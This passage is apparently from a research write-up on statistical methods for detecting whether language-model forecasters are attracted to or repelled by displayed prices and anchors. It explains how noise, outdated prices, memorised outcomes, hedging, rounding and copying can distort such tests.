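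The experiment therefore doesn't establish a pull toward 70%. Guaranteed profit doesn't show which way the estimates moved, and the battery note's effect may come partly from the presence of an odd remark, whatever its content. Comparing the battery note with the coffee note, and checking whether the estimates for the four ranges add up to more than 100%, would be a better test. The gut-feeling note is harder to interpret because it supported an event in one conversation and the opposite in another. A model that gave it a little weight each time could be incoherent across conversations without making an error in any of them.

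Sampling noise explains little of gpt-oss-120B's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. The method also works for distant events. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008.

Coherent answers can still be biased. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) relies on de Finetti's theorem that nobody can guarantee a profit by betting against a set of probabilities if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. That distribution may still describe the world badly. Suppose a model sees prices of 36% for a cut and 64% for no cut, and should answer 44% and 56%. If it moves only half as far from each price as it should, it answers 40% and 60%. Both pairs of answers add up to 100%, so checking the sum would not reveal the bias. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated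 gpt-oss-120B's incoherence, so experiments meant to expose a displayed number's effect should ask related questions separately.

Paleka and colleagues include a check that applies the martingale property without waiting for news. The model estimates the probability of a weak jobs report, of a rate cut after a weak report, and of a cut after a strong one. If the answers are 50%, 64% and 24%, the model should give a cut a 44% chance today. An answer of 40% next to a displayed price of 36% would suggest attraction, provided the model had used the price as evidence in its conditional answers without being drawn toward it. If the price shifted those answers to 50% and 30%, they would imply 40%, and the check would not detect the attraction.

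Among the older models that Paleka and colleagues tested, more consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities, though other checks were poor guides to accuracy. But adjusting a model's forecasts to remove particular inconsistencies improved neither its accuracy nor its performance on other checks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training on forecasting questions reduced a small model's inconsistency by 15% overall but made its answers to opposite questions 46% less consistent.

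## Random variation and outdated references that imitate bias

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice. This sampling noise can make an unbiased model look repelled from a displayed number in one experiment and attracted to it in another.

### How the same noise produces opposite results

Suppose the best estimate typically lies 2 points from the reference, so p − r has a variance of 4, and repeated answers to a question have a variance of 1. Adding the noise, e, to the basic equation gives:

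f = r + k(p − r) + e

Assume that the noise averages zero and is unrelated both to p − r and to the luck in the outcome. The residual slope comes from regressing y − f on f − r, which are now:

y − f = (1 − k)(p − r) − e + luck

f − r = k(p − r) + e

The noise enters these two lines with opposite signs. An answer that comes out too high by accident raises f − r and lowers y − f, so noise pushes the slope down. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives:

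slope = [4k(1 − k) − 1] / (4k² + 1)

An unbiased model (k = 1) therefore has a slope of −0.2 instead of 0 and appears to be repelled from the reference. A model with k = 0.8 is attracted to the reference and should have a slope of 0.25, but its slope is about −0.10, so it appears mildly repelled.

Noise has the opposite effect when an experimenter compares answers before and after showing the reference. Suppose a model ignores the reference completely. Its average answer to each question, μ, typically lies 2 points from the reference, so r − μ also has a variance of 4. Its unprompted estimate is m = μ + e₁, and its answer with the reference in view is f = μ + e₂. Regressing f − m on r − m should give the weight on the reference, but:

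f − m = e₂ − e₁

r − m = (r − μ) − e₁

The noise in m now enters both lines with the same sign. If the reference has no effect, the slope is still 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2, so the model's estimate appears to have moved a fifth of the way toward it. If the true weight is v, the slope is (4v + 1)/5, so a true weight of 0.6 gives a slope of 0.68.

This assumes that the model gives the two answers in separate conversations. If the second prompt includes m and the model adjusts from there, the noise in m carries over into f and the false weight disappears. But showing a model its earlier answer can change how it responds to advice, as Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma.

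Noise makes the anchoring index less precise but doesn't bias it.

Even a small amount of noise can matter, because the residual slope depends on how the noise compares with the distance from the reference. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance came from differences between the survey responses and 4% from differences between repeated forecasts. At that ratio, if forecasts had a total variance of 100, the noise would have a variance of 4. With a p − r variance of 4, an unbiased model would have a slope of −0.5.

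People's forecasts are noisy too. *Quantifying noise in survey expectations* (Juodis and Kučinskas, 2023) attributes 10% to 30% of professional forecasters' mean squared error to noise.

The amount of noise also differs between models, which makes their slopes hard to compare. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a model trained with different scoring rules as the reward. Lower noise contributed to the gains from the logarithmic rule, while noise offset some of the gains from the spherical rule. In the example above, cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.25 would change an unbiased model's slope from −0.20 to −0.06, even if it used the reference in the same way.

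### Averaging answers or using a second one

Averaging ten independent answers to each question cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.1. The unbiased model's slope is then −0.1/4.1, or about −0.024, and the slope for a k of 0.8 is 0.20, close to the correct 0.25. Averaging ten unprompted estimates likewise cuts the false weight in the before-and-after design to about 0.024.

The averaged slope describes the model's average answer. The slope of −0.2 is still useful to someone who will see only one answer, because they should shrink that answer's distance from the reference by a fifth. However, it is not evidence that the reference repels the model.

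The other remedy is the ratio given earlier, which uses two answers to the same prompt, f₁ and f₂, to calculate 1/k. Subtracting 1 gives the residual slope without the effect of noise. If k is 0.8, the two averages in the ratio are 3.2 and 2.56, so the ratio is 1.25 and the slope is 0.25, the correct value. If the model tends to guess high or low, the analyst should first subtract the overall means from y − r, f₁ − r and f₂ − r. The same method works for the before-and-after design with two unprompted estimates.

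Statisticians call f₂ an instrument. Experimental economists use the same method with people. Healy's *Instrumental Variable (IV) to deal with Measurement Error (ME)* describes a proposal by Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv to measure traits such as risk aversion twice and use one measurement to correct for errors in the other. The drawback is imprecision. If a model nearly always answers close to the reference, the denominator is close to zero and the estimated slope can be very inaccurate.

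Repeating the same prompt also doesn't show how much the answer depends on its wording. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests whether models' probabilities obey the law of total probability, asks some questions in three wordings. It estimates the variance due to wording and subtracts a third of it from the variance of the three-wording averages. The remainder is the inconsistency that persists however the question is worded. In a test for attraction, using different wordings for f₁ and f₂ would remove wording effects along with sampling noise.

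### Errors that the model repeats every time

Averaging answers and using a second answer as an instrument don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the error with a variance of 1 comes from misreading the evidence the same way in each answer. Averaging ten answers then leaves the whole error in place, so the slope stays at −0.2. A second answer has the same error as the first, so it isn't a valid instrument.

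The slope then can't distinguish a model that overweights its own information from one that is repelled from the reference. If the price is 36% and the best estimate is 44%, either model could answer 48% every time, which gives a k of 1.5. Collecting more samples won't show which model it is.

A randomly assigned number can distinguish a model that exaggerates evidence from one that avoids any displayed number. Suppose the evidence on a different question supports 44%, and the prompt includes a slot-machine result of 20 or 60. The model that exaggerates evidence may answer 48% both times, giving an anchoring index of 0. If the other model avoids any displayed number with the same k of 1.5, it answers 56% after seeing 20 and 36% after seeing 60, giving an index of −0.5.

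A model might avoid market prices but ignore values from slot machines, so repeating the experiment with random values labelled as prices would be useful. The results would be harder to interpret, because a model that believes the label should move toward the price. Trusting its own information too much could reduce that movement to zero but wouldn't normally reverse it. A clear movement away from the price would therefore be good evidence of aversion, unless the model had reason to think that it shared the market's errors.

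### Forecasters who appear to herd and anti-herd

Clements showed that economic forecasters who pay no attention to one another can fail the usual tests for herding. In the basic model, each forecaster knows the latest value of, say, inflation and gets a private signal about the next one. If they weigh their signals properly, the tests correctly find nothing. Noise in their forecasts produces false results, and so does noisy information, where forecasters never observe even past values exactly:

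| Test | With noisy forecasts | With noisy information |
|---|---|---|
| Do revisions depend on how far the earlier forecast was from an older consensus? | apparent herding | apparent herding |
| Do errors depend on how far the forecast was from an older consensus? | apparent anti-herding | apparent anti-herding |
| Does the level of an older consensus help predict how far the next forecast will be from it? | no false result | false result |

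The slope is negative in the top two rows. If a forecast is too high by accident, the next one will probably be lower. When the first forecast was above the consensus, the revision looks like a move toward the group. The first forecast is also likely to exceed the outcome, which looks like an exaggerated departure from the group. In the revision test for displayed numbers described earlier, a negative slope counts as a sign of early repulsion, so researchers can give the same regression opposite labels.

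The test in the bottom row also controls for how far the previous forecast was from the consensus. That distance is noisy, but in the basic model it is unrelated to the level of the older consensus, so the noise doesn't distort the estimated effect of that level.

Clements defines noise broadly, to include giving a private signal the wrong weight, holding a mistaken view of long-run growth, and using a different forecasting model from everyone else. People can repeat such errors for years, so asking them again wouldn't necessarily remove the false result.

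Slow updating has similar effects. If forecasters revise only occasionally, the consensus contains information that those who haven't revised recently lack, so it helps predict their next revision. When information is noisy, averaging many forecasts cancels errors in individual signals, so the consensus would help any forecaster who used it. Clements calls these results false because nobody is imitating or avoiding anyone. But forecasters who ignore a consensus that would have improved their estimates can still meet the strict definition of repulsion, as can a model that ignores a useful price.

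A test that uses a consensus nobody had yet seen gives a false result even without noise, as with the South African inflation forecasts. Clements shows that the slope is then −1 in both of the top two tests, because a forecaster's distance from the consensus of a large group is entirely their own error.

Clements applied the tests to inflation and output forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using the roughly 150 people who had made at least ten forecasts at a given horizon. Depending on the variable and the horizon, the revision test found herding in 34% to 67% of forecasters, and the error test found anti-herding in 30% to 66%. The S-statistic was above 0.5 for 71% to 85% of them. The same forecasters can't have been both herding and anti-herding, but noise would produce this combination of results.

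The test that is robust to noise rejected independence for only 13% to 20% of forecasters. Clements concludes that the evidence for herding or anti-herding is weak, and that much of the anti-herding in other studies may be noise. Still, 13% to 20% is well above the 5% expected by chance, so noise in the forecasts can't fully explain the result. Noisy information or some real influence could explain the rest. A related paper, *Assessing Macro-Forecaster Herding* (Clements, 2018), combines two kinds of survey forecast from each person to distinguish using the consensus to improve accuracy from using it strategically.

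Noise can also change the apparent bias from one forecasting horizon to another. De Silva and Thesmar (2024) found in *Noise in Expectations* that stock analysts' forecasts get much noisier at longer horizons. A common test for over- and underreaction regresses forecast errors on forecast revisions, and the added noise reverses the sign of the coefficient whether or not the analysts' reaction to news has changed.

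### Correcting revision tests for noise

Akke and colleagues found the same problem in tests of how language models revise their beliefs. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose successive batches of experiments in tasks such as improving a protein or finding the best conditions for a chemical reaction. GPT-5-mini read each model's reasoning and estimated how likely that model thought each option was to belong to the best combination.

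The researchers then regressed each change in belief on the belief before it, as in the Martingale Score. If GPT-5-mini overstates a belief at one step, the next recorded change is too low. This makes the slope negative, which looks like overreaction to new data.

To measure this effect, Akke and colleagues simulated an agent that updated perfectly by Bayes' rule, and added about as much noise to its readings as they had estimated in GPT-5-mini's. The agent's slope should have been 0 but was −0.035. They then used the belief from one step earlier as an instrument, because its reading error should be unrelated to errors in later steps. The slope became 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

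The test that compares movement with the fall in uncertainty also needs a correction for reading errors. Each error creates a false move in one direction and then a false move back, which adds to the total movement. The correction estimates this added movement from the size of the reversals and subtracts it. For the simulated agent, this reduced the excess movement from 0.024 to about −0.001.

After both corrections, the real models still overreacted to new data, even when the prompt replaced the chemistry with unrelated labels such as cars and trees. Their estimates moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones.

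The correction wouldn't remove an error that GPT-5-mini made at every step, such as always overstating a model's confidence in a particular ingredient. The experiment had no displayed reference value, so the overreaction isn't evidence of attraction or repulsion. He and colleagues reported positive Martingale Scores, which suggest entrenchment. Independent reading errors lower the score, so they can't explain this result and may have hidden some of the entrenchment.

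### Prices that have gone out of date

Tests of attraction also go wrong when the analyst and the model use different reference values. ForecastBench displays a price that is ten days old when forecasts are due, because Karger and colleagues allow ten days to survey human forecasters. Teams entering language models get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, and the price may have changed a lot by then.

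If the newer price fully reflects the information in the older one, the difference between their Brier scores equals the average squared change in price. Dominus put that difference at about 0.0076, so prices typically moved about 9 percentage points in ten days.

Suppose the best estimate typically lies 8 points from the price the model used, and that this distance is unrelated to the change in price. Using the wrong price then changes the residual slope as follows:

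| What the model does | Price the analyst uses | Slope with the wrong price | Slope with the right price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the displayed price | newer price | −1 | can't be calculated |
| Uses the displayed price correctly | newer price | −0.54 | 0 |
| Copies a newer price found by search | displayed price | 0 | can't be calculated |
| Moves half as far as it should from a newer price | displayed price | 0.17 | 1 |

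If the analyst uses a newer price than the one the model saw, the model's lack of the last ten days of news looks like repulsion. If the model found a newer price than the one displayed and copied it, it appears to have made good use of the displayed price, and even strong attraction is almost undetectable in the results.

The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it scores tournament entries against the due-date price because the entries have search and other tools. That is reasonable for ranking forecasters, but a test of attraction needs the price the model used. A model that has read ten days of later news should give the displayed price less weight than when that price was new, so a large departure from an old price may be correct.

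ForecastBench's original design filled in a model's missing forecasts on market questions with the market price on the due date, so these look like perfect copies of the price. It also scored unresolved questions against the previous day's market forecast, so a model that departed from the price because it had information traders hadn't yet taken into account would look mistaken. Analysts should therefore use only forecasts that the model made itself, on questions that have resolved.

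Controlling what a model finds by searching is harder. *AIA Forecaster* blocks the websites of the largest prediction markets, but a news article could still quote their prices. For past questions, date filters on ordinary search engines aren't reliable either. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark built from 293 Polymarket questions, avoids such engines because a page can change after publication while its displayed date stays the same. The forecasting company FutureSearch built RetroSearch, a frozen search system that returns only content from before a chosen date. Saving every page the model reads would also let an analyst check which price it saw.

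### Questions whose outcomes the model remembers

A frozen search system can't remove what a model learned in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that leaked information about outcomes may have made earlier assessments of models' forecasting too optimistic. Such leaks can also make models' estimates appear to be drawn toward a reference.

Suppose a model would otherwise give the best estimate, but a vague memory moves its answer a fraction g of the way from there to the outcome:

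f = p + g(y − p)

Let V be the variance of p − r and L the variance of y − p, where p is the best estimate without the memory. The residual slope is then:

slope = g(1 − g)L / (V + g²L)

If best estimates typically lie 8 points from the price and outcomes typically lie 30 points from the best estimates, V is 64 and L is 900. Even a g of 0.1 then gives a slope of about 1.1, which suggests that the model moves less than half as far from the price as it should. The memory moves the answer in the right direction but not far enough, so the answer stays too close to the price, as it would under attraction. If the model remembers the outcome perfectly, g is 1 and the slope is 0, which looks like perfect use of the price.

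Partial memory also lowers the S-statistic and makes revisions continue away from the reference, both of which look like attraction. It can reduce the anchoring index toward zero, as it probably did for Bose's familiar facts. Sampling noise has the opposite effect on the residual slope, so it can hide the effect of partial memory. In the example with a g of 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 9 points would bring the slope back to 0. Murphy's plain forecasting agent varied by about that much between attempts.

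Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't reliably help. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) asked three open-weight models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to forecast US interest rates, inflation and growth a year ahead. One prompt gave the date as May 2005, supplied three current economic statistics and told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. Another gave the same statistics and instruction but said it was February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should have given similar forecasts in both cases.

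The researchers repeated this for 80 dates, with 100 answers to each version of the prompt, and none of the models passed. To check whether the models were responding to the year itself without remembering anything, the researchers moved the cutoff to August 2025, near the models' release, and compared only later dates. The differences were mostly much smaller, which suggests the models were using what they knew about the earlier years.

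The safest questions are those whose outcomes became known only after the model's release. Choosing outcomes from after the published training cutoff isn't enough, because that date may be inaccurate and, as Karger and colleagues point out, later stages of training can add newer information.

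## The ends of the scale, skewed quantities and exact copies

The corrections for sampling noise assume that random errors average zero, but near the ends of a probability scale they don't. Suppose the best estimate is 97% and random error would move a model's answers 5 points either way. The model can answer 92%, but it can't answer 102%, so it answers 100%. The two answers average 96% rather than 97%.

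Neither price had any effect on the answers, but the model appears to be repelled by one and attracted to the other. The average of 96% is 3 points from a price of 99% when it should be 2, so k is 1.5 and the model appears to be repelled. It is 6 points from a price of 90% when it should be 7, so k is about 0.86 and the model appears to be attracted. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because they still average 96%. A second answer isn't a valid instrument either, since the limit at 100% pushes both answers down.

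*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) describes a milder version of the problem that arises even when no answer reaches the limit. Random error tends to push an average probability toward 50%, because answers near an end of the scale have less room to move toward that end than away from it. For example, if a model gives two answers whose log-odds are 1 unit below and 1 unit above the value for 97%, the answers are 92.2% and 98.9%, which average 95.6%.

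The median avoids this effect, and averaging log-odds arguably does too. But the log-odds of 100% are infinite, so an analyst who averages log-odds must replace any answer of 100% with a lower value, and the result depends on the value chosen. For answers of 92% and 100%, replacing 100% with 99% gives an average of 97.1%, while replacing it with 99.9% gives 99.1%. The median is safer when there are many answers to each question.

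An extreme price also leaves the estimate little room to move on one side. If the price is 98%, the best estimate can be at most 2 points higher, so a model that moves only half as far as it should is wrong by at most 1 point. Outcomes at that price have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so detecting the error would take at least 1,500 independent questions with estimates above the price. Half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within 5 points of 0% or 100%, and these contain less evidence about attraction than one would expect from their number.

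The same limit applies to random anchors. Suppose a model answers 90% with no anchor and always moves a fifth of the way toward any anchor. An anchor of 99% raises its answer by 1.8 points, and an anchor of 10% lowers it by 16. The low anchor appears to have a much stronger effect, even though the model moves the same fraction of the way toward each.

### Reluctance to give extreme answers

A model may also avoid extreme probabilities whether or not it sees a price. *AIA Forecaster* reports that language models often hedge toward 50%, for example by answering 60% when the right probability is 85%. Even when the outcome is certain, they may answer 95% on the grounds that something unexpected could happen. The paper suggests that training on human feedback is the likely cause.

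This habit can look like attraction or repulsion, depending on the price. Suppose a model moves every probability a tenth of the way toward 50% and otherwise uses the price correctly:

| Price | Best estimate | Answer | k | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 68% | 0.8 | attraction |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 1.8 | repulsion |
| 95% | 97% | 92.3% | −1.35 | wrong side of the price |

Across many questions, repulsion can dominate. If prices have a standard deviation of 30 points and best estimates typically lie 3 points from the price, this model's residual slope is about −0.50, the same as for a model that moves twice as far from the price as it should.

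Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, found such caution in models that were shown the market price. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, gives every model the same news articles and the same prices from the prediction market Kalshi. When the market was nearly certain, Llama 4 Scout rarely gave an equally extreme probability. Claude Sonnet 4 also tended to stay below high prices, although it sometimes went slightly above prices of 50% to 60%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 also gave less extreme probabilities than the market, but stayed closer to it throughout. Newer models have since replaced all four.

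Whether the caution was a mistake is less clear. The comparison includes only markets that resolved "Yes", where a lower probability always scores worse. If prices of 95% are well calibrated, one in twenty of those events doesn't happen, and a cautious answer scores better on those. The market may also have been too confident. Across all 1,367 events in the benchmark, the market's average calibration gap was 6.9 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, so some of Claude's caution may have been justified. Llama 4 Scout's caution was more likely a mistake, since its Brier score was worse than the market's (0.219 compared with 0.187).

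The comparison also doesn't show whether the models were avoiding extreme answers or extreme prices, because every prompt in it contained the price. Yang and colleagues did run models on 100 events with the news alone, the price alone, both or neither, but they used these runs to compare Brier scores. Comparing the models' answers on near-certain markets with and without the price would help to settle the question.

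Not every forecasting system hedges too much. Multiplying log-odds by √3, which moves probabilities away from 50%, improved the Brier score of *AIA Forecaster* on one set of ForecastBench questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076. When Yuan and colleagues applied the same factor to their system, its Brier score worsened slightly from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

Even an improvement doesn't prove that a model's individual answers are too cautious. Both systems average several forecasts, and averaging alone can pull probabilities toward 50%. The best factor for the superforecasters' predictions was also almost the same, at 1.72. So an analyst has to measure hedging in the model under test.

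### Separating reluctance from repulsion

Suppose the price is 99%, the best estimate is 97% and a model answers 92%. This is repulsion by the strict definition, with a k of 3.5. Four checks help show whether the price caused the low answer.

Removing the displayed price helps test whether it affected the estimate. If the model also answers 92% without the price, the price probably didn't cause that answer. If it answers 97% without the price and 92% with it, the price may really be repelling the estimate.

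To reverse the question, the experimenter asks whether the event will fail to happen and shows a price of 1%. A model that simply guesses low should again answer too low, between 0% and 3%. An answer of 8% rules out that explanation, but it could come from either a reluctance to give extreme answers or repulsion from extreme prices.

**Splitting the results by reference level** helps distinguish a model that avoids any displayed price from one that only avoids extreme answers. The first should also move too far from prices of 40% and 60%, while the second should show little repulsion there and may even appear attracted. A model could still avoid only extreme prices, so this check works best together with answers given without the price.

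**Add distance from 50% to the regression.** The residual slope regression becomes:

y − f = a + b(f − r) + c(f − 0.5) + luck

For the model that moves every probability a tenth of the way toward 50%, b is now 0 instead of −0.50, and c is about 0.11. The regression needs prices from across the scale, because if every price is close to 95%, f − r and f − 0.5 rise and fall together and the regression can't separate their effects. Random variation in f still distorts both coefficients, so the analyst also needs averaged answers or a second answer to each question.

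But extremeness shouldn't always be measured from 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. A cautious model might lower 40% to 30%, and the regression above would classify this as exaggeration. If a base rate is well established, the analyst should use it in place of 0.5.

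### Which anchor looks stronger depends on the scale

Suppose a model answers 20% with no anchor, 10% after a low anchor and 36% after a high one. Three reasonable ways of measuring the change give three different results:

| Scale | Effect of low anchor | Effect of high anchor | Stronger anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | down 10 points | up 16 points | high |
| Logarithmic | divides the probability by 2 | multiplies it by 1.8 | low |
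| Log-odds | divides the odds by 2.25 | multiplies them by 2.25 | neither |

For probabilities, log-odds have the advantage of treating an event and its opposite alike. If the question were about the event not happening, the answers would be 80%, 90% and 64%, and both anchors would still change the odds by a factor of 2.25. On the logarithmic scale, the same anchors would change these answers by factors of 1.125 and 1.25, and the anchor that had the stronger effect before would now have the weaker one.

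For quantities that can't go below zero but have no upper limit, a linear scale tends to make high anchors look stronger than low ones. Suppose a model estimates 100 with no anchor and moves 30% of the way toward any anchor on a logarithmic scale. It answers about 50 after an anchor of 10, and about 200 after an anchor of 1,000. The high anchor moves the answer by about 100 units and the low anchor by about 50, though both change it by a factor of about 2.

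This doesn't directly explain why Owusu and Feldman found that high anchors moved more probability than low ones, because they used total variation distance, which ignores the numerical values of the candidate answers. But their result depends on which candidates are on the list. For Gandhi's age at death, the candidates were 64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79, and the anchors were 64 and 79. Two other candidates are within two years of the high anchor, and none is within two years of the low one.

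Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities for all nine candidates, and an anchor triples the weight of each candidate within two years of it. The high anchor then moves 27% of the probability and the low anchor moves 16%, although the model follows the same rule for both. The expected value rises by 2 years after the high anchor and falls by 1.6 after the low one. If the nine candidates were two years apart, from 64 to 80, and the anchors were again the two ends of the list, the two effects would be equal in size.

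Uneven spacing could account for part of the asymmetry if many of the other lists had it too. It is less likely to explain the differences between the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model, because all the models received the same lists. In the base models, at least 92% of the shifts went toward the anchor, whether it was low or high. In the instruction-tuned models, the figure was 78% to 86% for high anchors but only 50% to 64% for low ones. Instruction tuning probably changed how the models responded. A cleaner test would use evenly spaced lists and put both anchors the same number of steps from the unanchored answer.

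Rating scales present a similar problem. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five language models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales, then converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its range or whether it allowed decimals, shifted ratings by about 0.10 on average and moved about 20% of texts into a different category. Some of this is unavoidable, because a text that deserves 0.3 must get 0 or 0.5 on a three-point scale of whole numbers. An experiment on the effect of showing an earlier score should therefore use the same scale whether or not that score is shown.

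### Skewed quantities

Pierdzioch and colleagues point out that averaging the two sides of the S-statistic cancels the gap between the mean and the median of a skewed quantity. But this works only if the skew is similar on both sides. Suppose an honest forecaster reports the mean of each company's possible sales, and the logarithm of sales is normally distributed. The estimates above the reference are mostly for young companies, whose log sales have a standard deviation of 0.5, and those below it are mostly for utilities, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The forecaster then overshoots 60% of the time above the reference and undershoots 48% of the time below it, so S is 0.54, which looks like mild repulsion. With about 610 questions on each side, the forecaster has an 80% chance of failing the test, and that chance rises with more data.

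Asking for the median solves this problem for the S-statistic but can create one for the residual slope. If log sales always have a standard deviation of 0.5, actual sales average 13% more than an honest estimate of the median, so the average error in dollars grows with the estimate. If the estimate's distance from the reference is unrelated to the reference's size, the residual slope is about 0.13, and the honest forecaster appears to be drawn toward the reference, with a k of 0.88.

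Taking logarithms of y, f and r removes the false slope, because log sales have the same mean and median. If the prompt asks for the mean, the analyst should keep the original units. The S-statistic is the same either way, because logarithms don't change which of two positive numbers is larger.

### Copies that the tests can't see

Because the S-statistic leaves out answers equal to the reference, a model can copy the reference most of the time and still pass.

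Suppose a model answers 1,000 numerical questions and copies the reference on 600 of them. Of the other 400 answers, 200 are above the reference, and 100 of these overshoot. The remaining 200 are below the reference, and 100 of these undershoot. S is then ½ × (100/200 + 100/200) = 0.5.

If the best estimate also equaled the reference on the 600 copied questions, copying added no error. But suppose that, on copied and other questions alike, best estimates typically lie 5 units from the reference and outcomes typically lie 10 units from the best estimates. Copying then raises the average squared error on the copied questions from 100 to 125. The model's average k is only 0.4, yet S can't distinguish it from a model that uses the reference perfectly.

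The residual slope also misses copied answers. For a copied answer, f − r is zero, so it has almost no effect on the slope as long as best estimates lie above the reference about as often as below it. The slope in this example is 0, the same as for correct use.

Collecting two answers to each question may reveal the copying. If the model copies 60% of the time, independently in each answer, the ratio given earlier for 1/k is 2.5, which correctly gives a k of 0.4. If it copies on the same 600 questions both times, the ratio is 1 and does not reveal the copying.

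A more reliable check is to sort the questions by whether the unprompted estimate m, rather than the answer f, is above or below the reference. This check includes the copied answers. If m is always on the same side of the reference as the best estimate, copied answers overshoot only 35% of the time when m is above the reference and undershoot only 35% of the time when it is below. Across all 1,000 questions, S falls to 0.41, more than five standard errors below 0.5. The check is weaker if m and the best estimate are often on opposite sides of the reference.

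An analyst can also test whether the copying reduced accuracy by regressing y − r on m − r for the copied questions alone. The slope is the weight the unprompted estimate should have received. If the slope is close to zero, ignoring that estimate reduced accuracy very little.

Randomly assigned anchors can also reveal copying, though the usual median can exaggerate or hide it. Suppose a model would always answer 50 to a question with no anchor, and the anchors are 20 and 80:

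| Share of answers that copy the anchor | Index using medians | Index using means |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 |

Copying has no effect on the median when it is below 50%, but determines the median once it is above 50%. Researchers should therefore report the copy rate with each of these tests. In the example of 1,000 questions, they would report an S of 0.50 from 400 answers and a copy rate of 60%.

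### Rounding and the choice of tolerance

A copy rate depends on how close an answer must be to count as a copy. Dominus, who took the half-point threshold from the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that a wider one raises copy rates steeply. Neither a narrow nor a wide tolerance works for every model. Here are three imaginary models whose displayed prices are whole percentages spread evenly across the scale:

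| Model | Within 0.5 points of the price | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies, then rounds to the nearest 5% | 20% | 100% |
| Never copies, typically differs by 8 points | 5% | 25% |
| Never copies, typically differs by 2 points | 20% | 79% |

With a tolerance of half a point, the model that always copies has the same copy rate as one that never does. The wider tolerance includes all the copies, but it also counts most of the independent answers close to the price as copies.

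Rounding also affects the S-statistic. If a model copies an inflation forecast of 2.36% but writes 2.4%, the test counts its answer as a departure above the reference. Rounded copies overshoot about as often as the forecasts themselves would, so they pull S toward 0.5. The test should therefore exclude near matches as well as exact ones, with a tolerance of at least half the unit to which the model usually rounds.

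Matches with unrounded prices are better evidence of copying than matches with round ones. A model that tends to give round numbers may answer 40% without copying, but it is less likely to answer 37%. An experimenter can also try to reduce rounding through the prompt. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt telling models not to favour round numbers unnecessarily. If such an instruction is used, it should also appear in the prompts without a reference, since it may change the answers in other ways.

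The prompts without the price also show how many matches to expect by chance. If 60% of answers match the price when it is shown and 25% match when it isn't, showing the price raised the match rate by 35 percentage points. The analyst should choose the main tolerance before seeing the results and also report the match rate at one narrower and one wider tolerance. Near the ends of the scale, even a tolerance of half a percentage point can be too wide. An answer of 99.5% next to a price of 99.9% would count as a copy, though it implies a 0.5% chance that the event won't happen, five times the 0.1% implied by the price.
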